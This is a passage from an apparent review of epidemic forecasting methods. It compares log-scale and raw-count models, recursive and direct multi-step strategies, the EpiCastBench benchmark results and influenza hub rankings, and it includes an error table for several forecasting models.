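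The logarithm helps because it brings the one-step model closer to how epidemics grow. If admissions rise from 500 to 1,000 in a week, a model that repeats the latest change in the raw count predicts 1,500 next week and 3,000 in four weeks. On the log scale, repeating the latest change predicts 2,000 and 16,000. Neither is a good forecast of a real epidemic, but a linear model on the log scale can learn how quickly growth fades, using data from both small and large outbreaks. It also treats a 20% error at 50 admissions like a 20% error at 5,000, so its intervals widen as admissions rise. In raw counts, intervals that are right on average would be too wide in summer and too narrow at the peak.

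When a recursive model forecasts the logarithm of a count, converting the forecast back to a count gives the median, which is the right centre for the WIS. In the hospital example, the average at four weeks is 259, 16% above the median of 223. A planner adding up expected patients across many hospitals would need the averages.

A longer history can matter as much as the choice of scale. Early FluSight models had very little training data because the national system that counts influenza admissions began during the COVID-19 pandemic. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* tested ARIMA models with and without an artificially extended history, using the same forecasting strategy in both cases. Models with the extended history had errors 11% to 22% lower than a forecast that repeats the latest value, while the best model without it had an error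 about 21% higher than that forecast.

Flusion, a University of Massachusetts model also shown in CDC's plots, deals with the same shortage by training on two other influenza measures with longer records. It combines a Bayesian autoregressive model, trained only on admissions, with two sets of boosted trees that predict quantiles and are trained on all three measures. Because Flusion mixes strategies as well as data, we can't tell from its results what either strategy contributed.

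### EpiCastBench

*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 40 epidemic datasets, each with 4 to 107 related series. The datasets cover eight diseases, including COVID-19, dengue, measles and tuberculosis, and range from 60 to 2,088 time steps. The forecast horizons are 7, 14 and 30 days for daily data; 4, 8 and 12 weeks for weekly data; and 6, 12 and 24 months for monthly data.

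The pretrained models TimesFM and Chronos-2 had the lowest typical errors at every horizon. TimesFM ranked best at long horizons and Chronos-2 at medium and short ones, but the differences were not statistically significant. Random forests, boosted trees and a simple linear network were competitive at short horizons but fell behind as the horizon grew. Repeating the latest value did worst. The pretrained models' advantage was less consistent on short series with many zeros, and older machine-learning methods often did better on mosquito-borne diseases, which come in sudden outbreaks.

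Several features of the test favour the pretrained models. The other models ran with their default settings and learned from a single dataset, which sometimes had fewer than 100 time steps. The data are public, so the pretrained models may have seen some of them in training. Of the 40 datasets, 21 are about COVID-19, so waves of the same pandemic count many times.

The benchmark doesn't compare recursive and direct forecasting. Panja and colleagues trained the models to read 24 values and predict the next 12. Forecasts of up to 12 steps therefore don't feed predictions back into the model, while a 30-day forecast takes three blocks of predictions and a 24-month forecast takes two. All weekly forecasts fit in one block. The effect of feedback therefore can't be separated from the effects of horizon length and data frequency. The benchmark also scores only point forecasts, so it doesn't evaluate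 prediction intervals.

### Tests that change only the strategy

Few epidemic studies change only the multi-step strategy while keeping the model and data fixed. The clearest example is *Comprehensive learning particle swarm optimization enabled modeling framework for multi-step-ahead influenza prediction* (2021), which compares three strategies, including recursive and joint forecasting, using a support vector machine and a small neural network. The recursive strategy usually ranked well two and three weeks ahead, and the joint strategy did better from four weeks on. The ranking also depended on the learner. On one error measure, the recursive strategy was best at most horizons with the neural network, while the joint strategy was best with the support vector machine.

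The paper attributes the pattern to the accumulation of errors in recursive forecasts. Noisy counts could also explain it. If a one-step model learns mostly from week-to-week noise, it forecasts one week ahead about as well as the data allow but misses slower growth that matters at four weeks. The recursive forecast would then be worse even though each step adds very little error.

*Multi-step prediction for influenza outbreak by an adjusted long short-term memory* runs a similar test on US doctor visits for influenza-like illness, 2 to 13 weeks ahead. It trains one kind of recurrent network under four schemes, some recursive and some that predict each horizon independently. The inputs are the current value, the 52 before it and the 52 changes between them. A recursive forecast for week 13 still has 41 real values among its 53 levels, so the feedback from earlier predictions is much weaker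 than in a model that uses only the last few weeks. A comparison on short windows could give a different result.

Other evidence favors the recursive strategy. For example, the negative binomial network for case counts beat a direct version of itself at every horizon. Studies of real hospital forecasts often choose one strategy at the outset. *Forecasting hospital-level COVID-19 admissions using real-time mobility data* describes both strategies, notes that a direct forecast 21 days ahead would take 21 models, and uses recursion.

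*Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) compares models and labels each one by its forecasting strategy. Almost all the best models for forecasting influenza-like illness one to four weeks ahead output the whole period at once.

| Model | MSE, week 1 | MSE, week 2 | MSE, week 3 | MSE, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST-Epidemic | 0.133 | 0.335 | 0.523 | 0.686 |
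| LSTM-direct | 0.145 | 0.350 | 0.564 | 0.735 |
| iTransformer-Epidemic | 0.153 | 0.379 | 0.601 | 0.827 |
| TimesNet | 0.278 | 0.579 | 0.934 | 1.155 |

None of these four models feeds its predictions back in as inputs, yet their MSEs are four to five times as high at four weeks as at one week. The models also differ from one another by more than strategies do in most comparisons. At four weeks, TimesNet's MSE is about 70% higher than PatchTST-Epidemic's. When the best models in a table share a strategy, the reason may be that developers chose that strategy for the better networks.

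Hub rankings also can't show whether recursive or direct forecasting is more accurate, because the teams' forecasts differ in other ways too. Teams choose their own data, and some include reported cases, hospital records or people's movements while others use only the series they forecast. They adjust for data revisions differently, change their models during the season, and miss different weeks. A mechanistic model that runs forward and a quantile model that predicts each horizon separately differ in all these ways at once.

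The forecasts in a hub are also not independent, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. A FluSight model that submitted everything in 2022–23 made 6,240 forecasts, for 52 places, 30 weeks and four horizons. But influenza rose and fell across the country in one early wave, so a model that happened to suit that wave did well almost everywhere. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH went from below the baseline to first place in a single year, which shows how much a ranking can depend on the season. To compare strategies, a team would have to submit a recursive and a direct version of the same model for several seasons, with the same data and the same corrections for late reports.
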